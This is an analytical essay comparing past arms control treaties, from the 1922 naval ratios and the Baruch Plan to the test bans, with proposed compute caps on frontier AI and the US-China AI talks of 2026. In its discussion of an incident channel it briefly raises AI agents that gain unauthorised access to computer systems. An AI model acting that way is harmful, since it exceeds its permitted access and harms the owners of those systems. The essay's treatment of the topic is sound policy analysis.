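Advantages in areas that a treaty did not limit mattered most in 1963, when the United States had more experience of underground testing, and in 1972, when it was ahead in multiple warheads. When the 1996 test ban was signed, the United States had the best computers and the most test records. Lagging powers can also exploit what a treaty leaves unrestricted, as Japan did with cruisers in the 1920s. Some of these advantages fade faster than others. The Soviet Union deployed multiple warheads about five years after the United States, but no country can match the American test records without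 many more tests.

Only the test bans left the leader a substitute for what they prohibited, with underground tests still allowed in 1963 and simulation in 1996. Both times the government also had to satisfy its own weapons establishment. Perkovich thinks this is usual, because American military leaders generally want funding for other weapons before they endorse a limit. In early 1972 Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary, complained that the SALT talks were becoming a way to "sandbag the Congress" into heavy new arms spending.

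In several cases the lagging powers got something in return for accepting limits. Japan obtained the freeze on Pacific bases in 1922 and a higher overall ratio in 1930. The 1968 treaty offered civil nuclear technology to states that gave up the bomb, and some of them had American protection. In 1963 the United States gave the Soviets little beyond dropping its demand for inspections, but they needed little if, as Senator Fulbright believed, they thought they had nearly caught up.

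It is hardest to show that shared danger led governments to sign. Fear of nuclear war and of the bomb's spread helps explain the treaties of 1963 and 1968 and the limit on missile defences. But the danger of nuclear war lasted throughout the Cold War, including in 1985, when Washington refused to join Gorbachev's pause in nuclear testing. That danger therefore cannot by itself explain why governments signed when they did. The Cuban missile crisis is better evidence that danger led to agreement, because the test ban followed within ten months.

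### Where the declining-leader argument fits

Britain, in signing the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, is the best example of a leader that signed because it expected to decline, although it could get only equality with the United States. The same explanation also fits how the superpowers treated other countries in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

It fits the United States of 1922 badly. The Americans had the largest building programme and the strongest industry, so their relative position was improving. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, quotes President Warren Harding's plan to talk patiently with the other naval powers first. If they refused and a race followed, Harding said, "the United States is going to go to it".

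In this case the follower, Japan, was the one locking in its position, because it expected to lose ground. During the conference, navy officials in Tokyo told Katō Tomosaburō that Japan obviously could not compete with the United States in numbers. Katō told colleagues that keeping the Americans and British "tied down" to the ratio would help Japan. If all three navies had completed the new ships on Hughes's list, Japan would have fallen from 60 to 53 percent of American strength.

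A freeze appeals to whichever side expects to lose ground, and the other side needs a separate reason to agree. The United States probably agreed in 1922 because Congress was unwilling to pay for all the ships the country could build. The declining-leader argument covers this case if a country's prospects are judged by what its legislature will pay for instead of what it could build. This version also covers the American decisions of 1930 and 1972, but it is harder to refute, since almost any leader that signs a treaty can claim it would have done worse without one.

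The best test is a forecast that officials made before the negotiations for people they did not need to persuade. The Admiralty's projections come close, as do the internal positions of Nixon's defence officials, who revised their missile defence proposals as their expectations of Congress changed. Defense Secretary McNamara's Senate testimony for the 1963 test ban is also more credible because he had made a similar argument to Kennedy in private a year earlier.

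Claims directed mainly at legislators deserve less trust. President Hoover's estimate of savings in 1930 and the 1972 forecast of more than 80 Soviet submarines both came from people promoting a treaty. Advocates have an incentive to overstate how strong their country will be with a treaty and how weak it will be without one. If the country's real position is worth 40 points with a treaty and 35 without, an advocate who claims 45 and 30 makes a gain of 5 look like 15.

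The 1996 nuclear test ban only partly fits the idea that leading powers use treaties to lock in their lead. Russia and China had more to learn from new tests than the United States did, which is a good argument for that idea. But the Clinton administration also wanted the ban to secure the extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Senate refused to ratify it.

### Offers that failed

Signed treaties are a selected sample because they include only the offers that followers accepted. Suppose leaders make 20 offers, of which 15 only freeze their lead and 5 also compensate the follower. If followers accept 2 of the 15 freeze-only offers and 4 of the 5 with compensation, freeze-only offers make up three-quarters of the offers but only a third of the treaties. Anyone who studied only the treaties would underestimate how often leaders try to lock in a lead without compensating the follower.

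Several failed offers would have favoured the leader and given the follower little in return. In 1919 Lloyd George wanted the United States to accept a limit that kept Britain ahead. In 1970, before the Soviets had begun testing multiple warheads, the United States offered to ban such tests. Both followers were rising powers, and they refused. Some other failures had different causes. At Geneva in 1927, for example, Britain and the United States disagreed over their cruiser needs.

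Failed offers can also mislead, because governments do not always want their offers accepted. Perkovich writes that recent American administrations have offered China terms they knew it would reject, and that these offers helped win money for new weapons. Even such an offer may be accepted. In 1981 the Pentagon official Richard Perle persuaded President Reagan to propose eliminating a class of intermediate-range missiles, partly to win support in Congress for new weapons. Six years later Gorbachev's government surprised many people by agreeing.

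### The Baruch Plan of 1946

The United States made its most ambitious failed offer of arms control when it was the only country with atomic bombs. In January 1946 the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission to find a way to control them. A committee under two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, prepared a plan, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its main author.

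*The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) describes a March 1946 report that proposed an international authority to own all uranium and thorium mines, oversee nuclear research and production, and license peaceful uses. Experts then thought uranium ore was rare, so control of the mines seemed a practical way to prevent bombs even after the science became widely known. The report relied on openness and cooperation more than on punishment.

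President Truman would not give up American bombs without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own. He appointed Bernard Baruch to present the American position. Baruch kept the proposed authority but added penalties for violators. He insisted that the permanent members of the Security Council, including the Soviet Union, have no veto over those penalties.

Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) contains the speech in which Baruch announced his terms on 14 June 1946. The authority would take control of raw materials and dangerous plants in stages, and it alone could conduct research on atomic explosives. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when the whole system was working, with punishments in place. The authority would then also have full information on how to produce atomic energy. Baruch set no dates for these steps and said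 that a country needed "more than words" before it gave up a winning weapon.

He wanted to remove the veto because a state might break out of the agreement quickly. Another country might need several years to build a bomb from nothing. But once the basic knowledge was common and the authority had plants in several countries, a state that seized a plant might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which would leave little time for a debate in the Security Council.

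The order of the steps favoured the United States. The Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and laboratories and give up its bomb project while the Americans still had their bombs. If Washington had then refused to give them up, the Soviets would have had to start their project again. Even if both sides had ended with no bombs, only the Americans would have had experience of building and exploding them. In practice the plan was a two-class treaty that promised an equal ceiling of zero later.

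The Soviets also had an alternative, since they were already working on their own bomb with the help of secrets their spies had obtained from Los Alamos. They tested it in August 1949, a little over three years after Baruch's speech. If the transition to international control had lasted five years, the plan would have left them without a bomb for almost two years longer than building their own did.

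The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with states disarming completely before they set up international control. This was just as one-sided, because the Americans would have destroyed their bombs without knowing whether the Soviets were building any. According to OSTI's *International Control*, the United States was also demobilising its army quickly and feared Soviet troops in Europe, so it wanted to keep the bomb as a deterrent.

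Each government wanted the other to take the risk of the transition. They might have shared that risk by disarming in small steps, but the Soviets had no bombs to scrap in return. France was in a similar position in 1922, with no large building programme to bargain with.

On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted a report based on the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss 1946, *1946*, New York Herald Tribune). The vote shows why the veto mattered to Moscow, which could expect to lose almost any vote on punishments. The plan had no real prospects after that, and the commission admitted a stalemate in May 1948 (Wu 1972, *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress).

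Oppenheimer later called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". Nic Lewis, a historian at Los Alamos, told Summerscales that many people expected the Soviets to refuse, because they disliked Western inspectors and thought the United States already had an unfair advantage in the Security Council. The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, indicates that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. If so, a fairer American offer might also have failed.

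The outcome fits both the bargaining theory, in which a rising follower refuses to stop without compensation, and Coe and Vaynman's argument about monitoring that reveals too much. Either reason could have been enough on its own, so we cannot tell from this case which mattered more.

Some of Baruch's ideas survived in a weaker form. In 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share peaceful nuclear technology with countries that promised not to build weapons, which led to the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, other states gave up the bomb at once and the nuclear powers promised to disarm later. Moscow had objected to this sequence in 1946, but by the time of the treaty the Soviet Union was one of the nuclear powers.

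### Do treaties only record decisions already made?

Costlow and Dodge (2026) argue in *Enduring Arms Control Myths* that arms treaties often formalise restraint governments have already chosen. Costlow points out that in 1919 Britain told its armed forces to assume there would be no major war for ten years. The US Congress wanted to balance the budget, and Katō Tomosaburō said there was "no chance" of building Japan's eight-eight fleet. Dodge writes that the interwar agreements helped democracies justify the disarmament they "wanted to pursue anyway". Trachtenberg cites the strategist Colin Gray's similar saying that arms control works best when countries need it least.

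Yet Costlow and Dodge also argue that treaties restrain the United States. According to Costlow, Congress between the wars was reluctant to fund warships because it expected later treaties to limit or scrap them. Dodge complains that the United States has observed a total test ban that the Senate rejected. These claims are compatible with the first claim if a treaty records restraint when governments sign it and then makes that restraint harder to abandon. In that case the treaty does have an effect, and the remaining dispute is whether it restrains rivals as much as it restrains the United States.

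Plans made before the talks can help test the objection. They support Costlow on Japan's eight-eight fleet but not on Britain, whose government decided in the winter of 1920–21 to build new battleships even though it assumed it would not fight a major war for ten years. Plans are less useful for judging the American ships that were already 80 percent complete, because abandoning those was much more costly than cancelling a plan.

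One can also estimate a treaty's effect by comparing the weapons it limits with those it does not. Suppose a navy started 10 battleships and 10 cruisers in the decade before a treaty on battleships, and no battleships and 4 cruisers in the decade after. If a general wish to save money reduced both types equally, it accounts for 6 of the 10 battleships no longer started, and the treaty accounts for the other 4. This may overstate the treaty's effect, because admirals who cannot build battleships may ask for cruisers instead. If the navy would have started only 2 cruisers without the treaty, saving money accounts for 8 of the battleships and the treaty for only 2.

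Japan built many cruisers in the 1920s. Costlow quotes the historian Sadao Asada's view that the Japanese navy meant them as substitutes for battleships, and such a substitution is an effect of the treaty. The United States built few warships of any type, which supports Costlow's argument.

Countries that stayed outside the 1963 test ban provide another comparison. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union held no more atmospheric tests after signing it, while France held 46 and China 23. The superpowers still held some 1,200 underground tests, so they had not lost interest in testing. The treaty changed where they tested, and restraint that predated it does not explain the change well.

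The objection is stronger for the total test ban of 1996, because the Soviet Union had stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992. It is also strong for American missile defences, which Congress did not want to fund. Governments' behaviour after a limit expires is less useful evidence, because limits often end when relations are already bad. Japan began building the battleship *Yamato* in 1937, soon after the naval limits expired, but by then its government had very different aims than in 1922.

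### How long followers accepted inferiority

The next table compares how long some followers stayed in treaties that left them behind, and what they could still do about it.

| Form of limit | Follower | How long it stayed | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio, 1922 | Japan | Nearly 13 years before giving notice | Build cruisers freely until 1930 |
| Ratio, 1935 | Germany | Just under 4 years | Build up to 35 percent of the British fleet |
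| Freeze, 1972 | Soviet Union | The full 5 years | Add warheads to its missiles |
| Two classes, 1968 | Japan and West Germany | About 50 years so far | Use civil nuclear technology, rely on American protection |
| Partial activity ban, 1963 | Soviet Union, later Russia | 63 years so far | Test underground |
| Total activity ban, 1996 | China | 30 years so far, though the treaty is not in force | Build more weapons, use simulation |

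Lagging powers stayed in treaties longest when they had another way to improve their position or a protector to rely on. The Soviet Union could reduce the American lead in warheads without breaking the freeze on launchers. By Dodge's count, Soviet strategic nuclear weapons increased about fourfold between 1972 and 1985. Japan, by contrast, could not build more battleships under its ratio, and after 1930 it could not build more cruisers either.

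A ratio also makes a country's lower rank explicit, which angered many Japanese officers. But Japan left the treaty system even though it had equality in submarines, and both lagging powers under ratio treaties, Japan and Germany, came under expansionist governments in the 1930s that might have rejected any limit.

Japan's 13 years under the treaty also depended on its exit clause. Japan gave notice two days before the deadline for leaving on the earliest possible date, so it stayed about as long as the treaty required. The 13 years are therefore weak evidence of how long it would have accepted inferiority by choice.

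The two-class treaty has lasted much longer, but many of its members never wanted nuclear weapons. India, which had a strong reason to object to inferior status, never joined. The ABM Treaty set equal numerical limits for the leader and the follower. It lasted 30 years, until the leader, the United States, withdrew.

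## Proposed limits on frontier AI and their effect on the lead

Researchers have drafted treaties that would cap the computation used to train an AI model, much as the naval treaties capped battleship tonnage. Two of the drafts set the cap at 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP). How much the United States, the present leader, would lose under such a cap depends on how far ahead it is, and the size of its lead depends on whether it is measured in models, chips or computation.

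### How far ahead the United States is

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused, it estimates that the next closest competitor would catch up in a couple of years. Both figures are for the time a follower would need to reach the point where the leader stopped, so they can't be used to predict when it would overtake a leader that kept going.

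Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He does not estimate the lead in months.

The American lead appears much longer in chips than in models. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in chips. He was defending American export restrictions, so he had a reason to call the gap large. Even if he is right, the lead in models could be only months, because a Chinese company can train on chips it imports or rents abroad.

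Comparing training computation alone can make the lead look longer than it is. At least one model of 2025 took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from the same year, took about 4 × 10²⁴, or 1/125 as much. If developers quadruple their computation every year, that gap corresponds to a lead of three and a half years. Yet Scher and colleagues call R1 a near-frontier model and put the nearest Chinese company only six months behind. R1 may not have been China's largest training run, and a follower can also make up for less computation with better algorithms.

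R1 is also an open-weight model, which means its developer published the trained parameters and anyone can run or modify it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B is another, trained with about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each needed about a hundredth of the computation used to train the largest closed model of 2025. A limit on training would not remove the copies people have already downloaded, so every follower would still have access to at least this level of capability.

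### Two drafts with an equal ceiling

Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that forbids all large training runs. They want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it can be built safely. Miotti (2023) drafted an earlier treaty with the same compute ceiling in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*.

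| | Scher and colleagues | Miotti |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Oversight from | 10²² FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP |
| Existing models above the ceiling | Use may continue | Ban covers possession and use |
| Response to better algorithms | Restrict the research | Lower the thresholds |
| Chips | Larger groups only in monitored facilities | States report large groups |
| Who decides | Council led by the United States and China | Yearly conference, later an agency |

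The ceiling is low by current standards. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training compute of GPT-4, released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 20 times the ceiling. GPT-2, released in 2019, took 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, so Miotti's draft would regulate a model trained with that much compute. Scher and colleagues defend the low ceiling by arguing that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and that setting the limit too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. Their draft would let the parties change the ceiling later.

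The two drafts affect the lead differently because they treat existing models differently. Miotti's draft would prohibit possessing and using any system above the ceiling, so the leader would have to give up its best models. Scher and colleagues would preserve access to current, safe applications. Their ceiling works like an activity ban for models already in use, since the leader keeps what it has and the follower may not train anything comparable. Scher and colleagues still concede that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", and they are right over a longer period, because the United States could no longer use its chips and money to pull ahead.

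How long the leader's old models stay ahead depends on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose researchers learn each year to get the same performance from a third of the computation. A model trained at 10²⁴ FLOP would then match today's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP model in five to six years, and both countries could train one. If restrictions on research slowed the yearly gain to a factor of 1.5, catching up would take about 15 years. These restrictions would therefore prolong the American lead as well as reduce the danger.

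Miotti would lower the thresholds as algorithms improved, once the yearly conference agreed. At the same threefold yearly rate of improvement, a ceiling that held performance constant would fall below 4 × 10²² FLOP after three years and to 10²¹ after a little over six. By then the treaty would forbid training runs that many more organisations could afford, and monitoring would have to cover all of them.

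### Chips and breakout

Parties bound by the same limit on training can still have different numbers of chips. Scher and colleagues would allow groups of up to 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. The H100 is a common Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a reasonable guess is that it runs at half that speed in practice. The table shows how long different groups of chips would need for a training run of each size.

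| Chips | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14 days | 4 years | about 2,000 years |
| 50,000 | 7 minutes | 11 hours | 231 days |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 6 hours | 116 days |

An owner of 16 chips could secretly exceed the monitoring threshold in two weeks, but would need four years to reach the ceiling. A state with 100,000 chips could reach the ceiling in an afternoon. Supervision of its data centres is the only real barrier for such a state, so Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous physical access at first.

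If the agreement collapsed, the state with more chips would regain its lead. A leader with 100,000 chips would finish a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP training run almost four months before a follower with 50,000. Katō Kanji feared American shipyards in 1921 for the same reason. But a follower that cheated undetected for four months would cancel this advantage, so a leader that accepted the ceiling would depend heavily on detecting violations early.

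### Belfield's two classes of chip importer

Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. He does not propose a cap. He compares the agreement to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that treaty reserves nuclear-weapon status for states that tested a weapon before 1967, whereas a state could qualify for chip imports at any time by adopting the rules.

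Belfield's proposal extends existing American export controls and relies on the small number of suppliers in the AI chip industry. He writes that many steps in making the chips involve only one to three companies, while the controlled nuclear goods each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He would also like the United States and its allies to carry out frontier training runs in a joint project, and he leaves agreements with adversaries to the plan's last phase. A leader has little reason to object, since it gives up some secrecy and freedom from regulation but can keep building larger models.

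The offer's value to China depends on the value of access to American chips. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence, and Bessent reports a "paucity of orders" for it as China builds its own supply. On 20 November, President Donald Trump said that China would make chips itself if the United States did not sell them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If Bessent is right that Chinese chips are many years behind, the United States has years in which to trade access for regulation before exclusion stops being much of a penalty.

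Belfield's plan also depends on continued growth in computation. He thought a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP possible by 2030, using tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and five gigawatts of power. Few companies or states could afford such a run, and nobody could hide it. He conceded that major advances in algorithms, or in training across many scattered sites, would weaken the case for his institutions.

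### Comparing the forms of limit

The next table compares the forms using one set of numbers, in units of 10²⁴ FLOP. The leader's largest training run is 500 units and the follower's is 250. Without a treaty, both quadruple every year, so the follower is six months behind, as in the estimate by Scher and colleagues. The real gap in computation may be much wider.

| Form of limit | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Follower's lag |
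|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, at the start | 500 | 250 | 2 | 6 months |
| None, a year later | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 6 months |
| Freeze | 500 | 250 | 2 | 6 months |
| Ratio of 5:3, leader stays at 500 | 500 | 300 | 1.67 | 4.4 months |
| Ratio of 5:3, leader cut to 10 | 10 | 6 | 1.67 | 4.4 months |
| Equal ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Two classes, a year later, follower stuck at 250 | 2,000 | 250 | 8 | 18 months |

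The equal ceiling would cut the leader's largest training run by a factor of 500 and the follower's by a factor of 250, eliminating the leader's twofold lead. A freeze would preserve that lead, but the leader would gain nothing from the freeze in this case, because both sides would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

Both draft treaties set the same threshold for every party, so the 5:3 ratio in the table is included only for comparison with the battleship treaty of 1922. Deep cuts at a fixed ratio shorten the time a follower needs to catch up in ships, because a navy adds them one by one. Similar cuts in computation would leave the lag at 4.4 months, whether the leader is at 500 units or 10, because computation grows exponentially. This holds only if a follower that leaves the treaty resumes normal growth from its treaty level. If it still has its chips, it can return to large runs at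 once, and the number of chips matters more than the ratio of past runs.

A 5:3 ratio would also protect the leader less than it did with battleships. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a follower can close that 1.67-fold gap with less than six months of progress. To protect its lead, the leader would have to limit research too, or keep its own methods secret. A ratio of chips would be easier to check than a ratio of training runs, since chips can be counted like ships, but a follower could still catch up through better algorithms.

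In the two-class case, the follower's lag grows by a year every year, as long as it cannot make or rent the chips it needs. A follower would be very unlikely to agree to that without large compensation. The leader can impose it without a treaty, though, and American chip controls are an attempt to do so.

Scher and colleagues propose an equal ceiling, but it would still divide countries into two classes. The United States and China would keep their existing models and make up the first executive council. All other countries would have to stay below 10²⁴ FLOP without ever having trained a frontier model. They suggest offering these countries security and access to AI infrastructure, and sanctioning those that refuse. The two leaders would then share a lead over the rest of the world, as the superpowers did in 1968.

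### How the companies reason

The 2026 policy of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, ties pausing to a significant lead. A company six months ahead of its nearest rival could spend three months on safety work and still be in front. A company one month ahead has almost no time for such work, and if it paused, a less careful competitor might take the lead. The policy therefore makes a pause least likely when competition is closest.

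Scher and colleagues see the same problem and conclude that only a binding agreement can solve it. They describe a collective action problem in which each company might prefer that all stop but none gains by stopping alone. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, has indicated that he joined the race because he believes it would happen without him. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

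Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. At that level of risk, giving up a lead can be rational. Suppose a state values everything it has at 100 points, and a race carries a 10 percent risk of losing it all. A treaty that removed the risk would be worth 10 points, so the state should sign if its lead is worth less than that. If the risk were 1 percent, the lead would have to be worth less than 1 point. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of researchers at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, so most of those surveyed were less worried than Amodei. The researchers were also asked about AI that outperforms humans at every task, which did not yet exist.

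People who worry about the risk do not always support a cap. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay saying it was hard to imagine people controlling an AI a thousand times smarter than they are. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he asked researchers to leave the "default path" and build technology that gives people more autonomy. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and went further, calling for a pause in advanced development and a ban on superintelligence.

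### What Washington and Beijing want

The American government wants to keep the lead. Bessent told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead" and that the labs' "substantial lead" was the best protection against foreign AI, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026) reports. He also thinks the leading companies provide the best defence against AI-enabled cyberattacks. If he is right, a limit that made the United States lose its lead would leave it less safe as well as less powerful. Scher and colleagues would answer that the most dangerous system might be American.

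Trump's position has varied between speeches. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that week, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Back in Washington on 20 November, he announced that he and Xi Jinping would set up "joint guardrails" on AI because it might be "too super", but gave no details. The two statements are consistent if he would accept a bilateral arrangement but not a global one, though he has also argued that regulation would help China take the lead.

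On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and servers, cutting off some of the computing power they rent abroad. The rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none. He also said he would stop American companies from building data centres outside the country.

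China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the new rule. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that at the meeting Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. These statements do not commit China to limit its training runs. A lagging power gives up little by emphasizing safety, and the emphasis fits Beijing's effort to win over other countries with open-source AI, which Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) describes.

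### The talks of autumn 2026

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. China's statement the next day had nearly the same wording but called it an AI dialogue, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both statements set the next exchange for November and described its purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits. Miotti's draft treaty had also included a hotline, but the two governments adopted none of the draft's limits.

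Bessent expanded on the agenda in a speech on 10 November. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. A week later the November round was still due, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had explained who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

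Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He suggested starting with AI agents that gain unauthorised access to computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Either approach would leave both countries free to train whatever models they like, but an alert would reveal something about a lab's work to the rival. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well it protects such information.

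The most specific result so far came from the leaders' meeting on 19 November. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, but VOA found no mention of this in the written statements. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that by late November neither government had explained which operations count as major, how much human involvement is enough or how anyone would check. The understanding restricts one use of AI but does not limit the size or quality of the models. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition", which helps explain why the leaders could agree on it so easily.

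Analysts disagree about whom the talks help. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, thinks China's aim across this year's summits was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". For AI, delay would help the follower if Washington held back its chip controls to protect the talks, but Washington tightened them that same week. McGuire thinks the September summit's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can bear. He still sees some value in the dialogue because it could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence between them.

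## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI

Leading powers in earlier treaties could usually count the weapons being limited and had time to respond if a rival exceeded the limits. They often expected their lead to shrink, and kept some other way to compete. Frontier AI meets these conditions only in part. Inspectors could count chips much as navies counted ships, but the number of chips is a weaker guide to an AI model's capabilities than tonnage was to a fleet's strength. A state could also complete a forbidden training run in much less time than it would need to build a battleship.

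### Counting chips instead of tons

The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from a free-market American think tank, objects that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage." It argues that a model's parameter count is a poor guide to what it can do, and that lawful research looks just like research that breaks a treaty.

That is a good argument against counting parameters, but the draft treaties count chips and training computation instead. Counting a site's chips puts an upper limit on the training it could have hosted, whatever the owner says about how the chips were used. For example, 20,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second can perform at most about 5 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days.

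The count becomes less informative as algorithms improve. James Sanders, a researcher quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, says that reaching any given level of capability takes less computing power over time. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, therefore expects AI to keep improving under a compute cap. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as the previous section assumed, developers could train models as capable as today's largest under a fixed ceiling within six years. Warships also improved within their tonnage limits, but much more slowly.

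A low ceiling is also harder to police. A thousand chips running at half speed could reach the drafts' ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in 23 days, using roughly a thousandth of the power of a gigawatt data centre. A site that small would be much easier to hide than a shipyard.

The R Street Institute also cites two treaties as warnings. It says Japan left the Washington treaty in 1934 and built freely while the other parties remained constrained, but Japan was bound until the end of 1936, and the others soon loosened their own limits. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a better example. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. But the convention had no inspectors, so it shows the danger of an unverified ban and is only weak evidence against a verified one.

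### The charge that China would cheat

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) claims that Beijing "intends to cheat". It argues that American law would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, a former State Department expert on arms control with Russia makes the milder judgement that China has little willingness to make and keep serious commitments on AI safety.

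Dodge and Hochberg cite as evidence China's conduct under trade agreements and the German and Soviet records under arms treaties. This evidence doesn't establish what China intends for AI, but no American government could rule out cheating, so a treaty would have to work even if China tried to cheat. By Dodge and Hochberg's own account, other governments knew that Germany was violating the Versailles treaty and lacked the will to respond, so better inspection would not have helped. Baker finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems detected the few known attempts at serious violations, including the development of a banned type of missile.

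Dodge and Hochberg also say that computing time, model weights and engineers are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings", in a section that they disclose was largely written by the AI model Claude. Yet they want strict export controls that extend to chips already abroad, which would mean tracking the same chips without any right to enter Chinese data centres. They admit that chips get past the present controls. Singapore, for example, has charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. They make a better case against limits on how people use AI, since the same model can draft both a legal brief and a phishing campaign.

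AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing inspectors alongside staff in laboratories and data centres, where they could question employees and examine hardware. It compares hiding a training run from the inspectors to taking off in a plane without the air-traffic controller noticing.

Baker is more cautious, and considers only training on large numbers of specialised chips. He thinks states could make the main problems no worse than those nuclear inspectors managed, provided they first develop ways to check chips without exposing the owner's data and software. Nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear power facilities are, and the superpowers told each other where their weapon bases were, so states should be able to disclose where their data centres are. Nuclear inspection also grew in steps, as the superpowers accepted it for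 intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

Coe and Vaynman's problem, that monitoring can reveal too much, also applies to frontier AI. The inspectors that AI Frontiers describes would see research projects as well as hardware, and a better algorithm could be worth more to a lagging power than thousands of chips. A leader could reasonably open its data centres to inspectors and keep them out of its research offices, but then nobody would be checking the research, which can make chip counts less informative.

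### Whether the American lead will shrink

Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Such a short lead makes a freeze attractive to the United States, which could soon lose its lead, and unattractive to China, which could soon catch up. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) that international collaboration was the rational American response.

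The lead may not shrink. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study, compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms. The table shows its estimates of how many times larger the American total will be.

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
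| Let Chinese firms rent chips through American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strictly control sales, rental and smuggling | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Rhodium thinks something between the two policies is most likely. Suppose the governments considered freezing the ratio at 7 to 1 in 2027. The United States would want the freeze if it expected the ratio to fall to 3 by 2030, but not if it expected a rise to 17. China would want it if it expected 17, but not if it expected 3. Both would want the freeze if the United States feared 3 and China feared 17. Similar mutual pessimism helped produce the Washington treaty. However, the estimates cover all computing power, and China could use better algorithms to narrow the gap in models.

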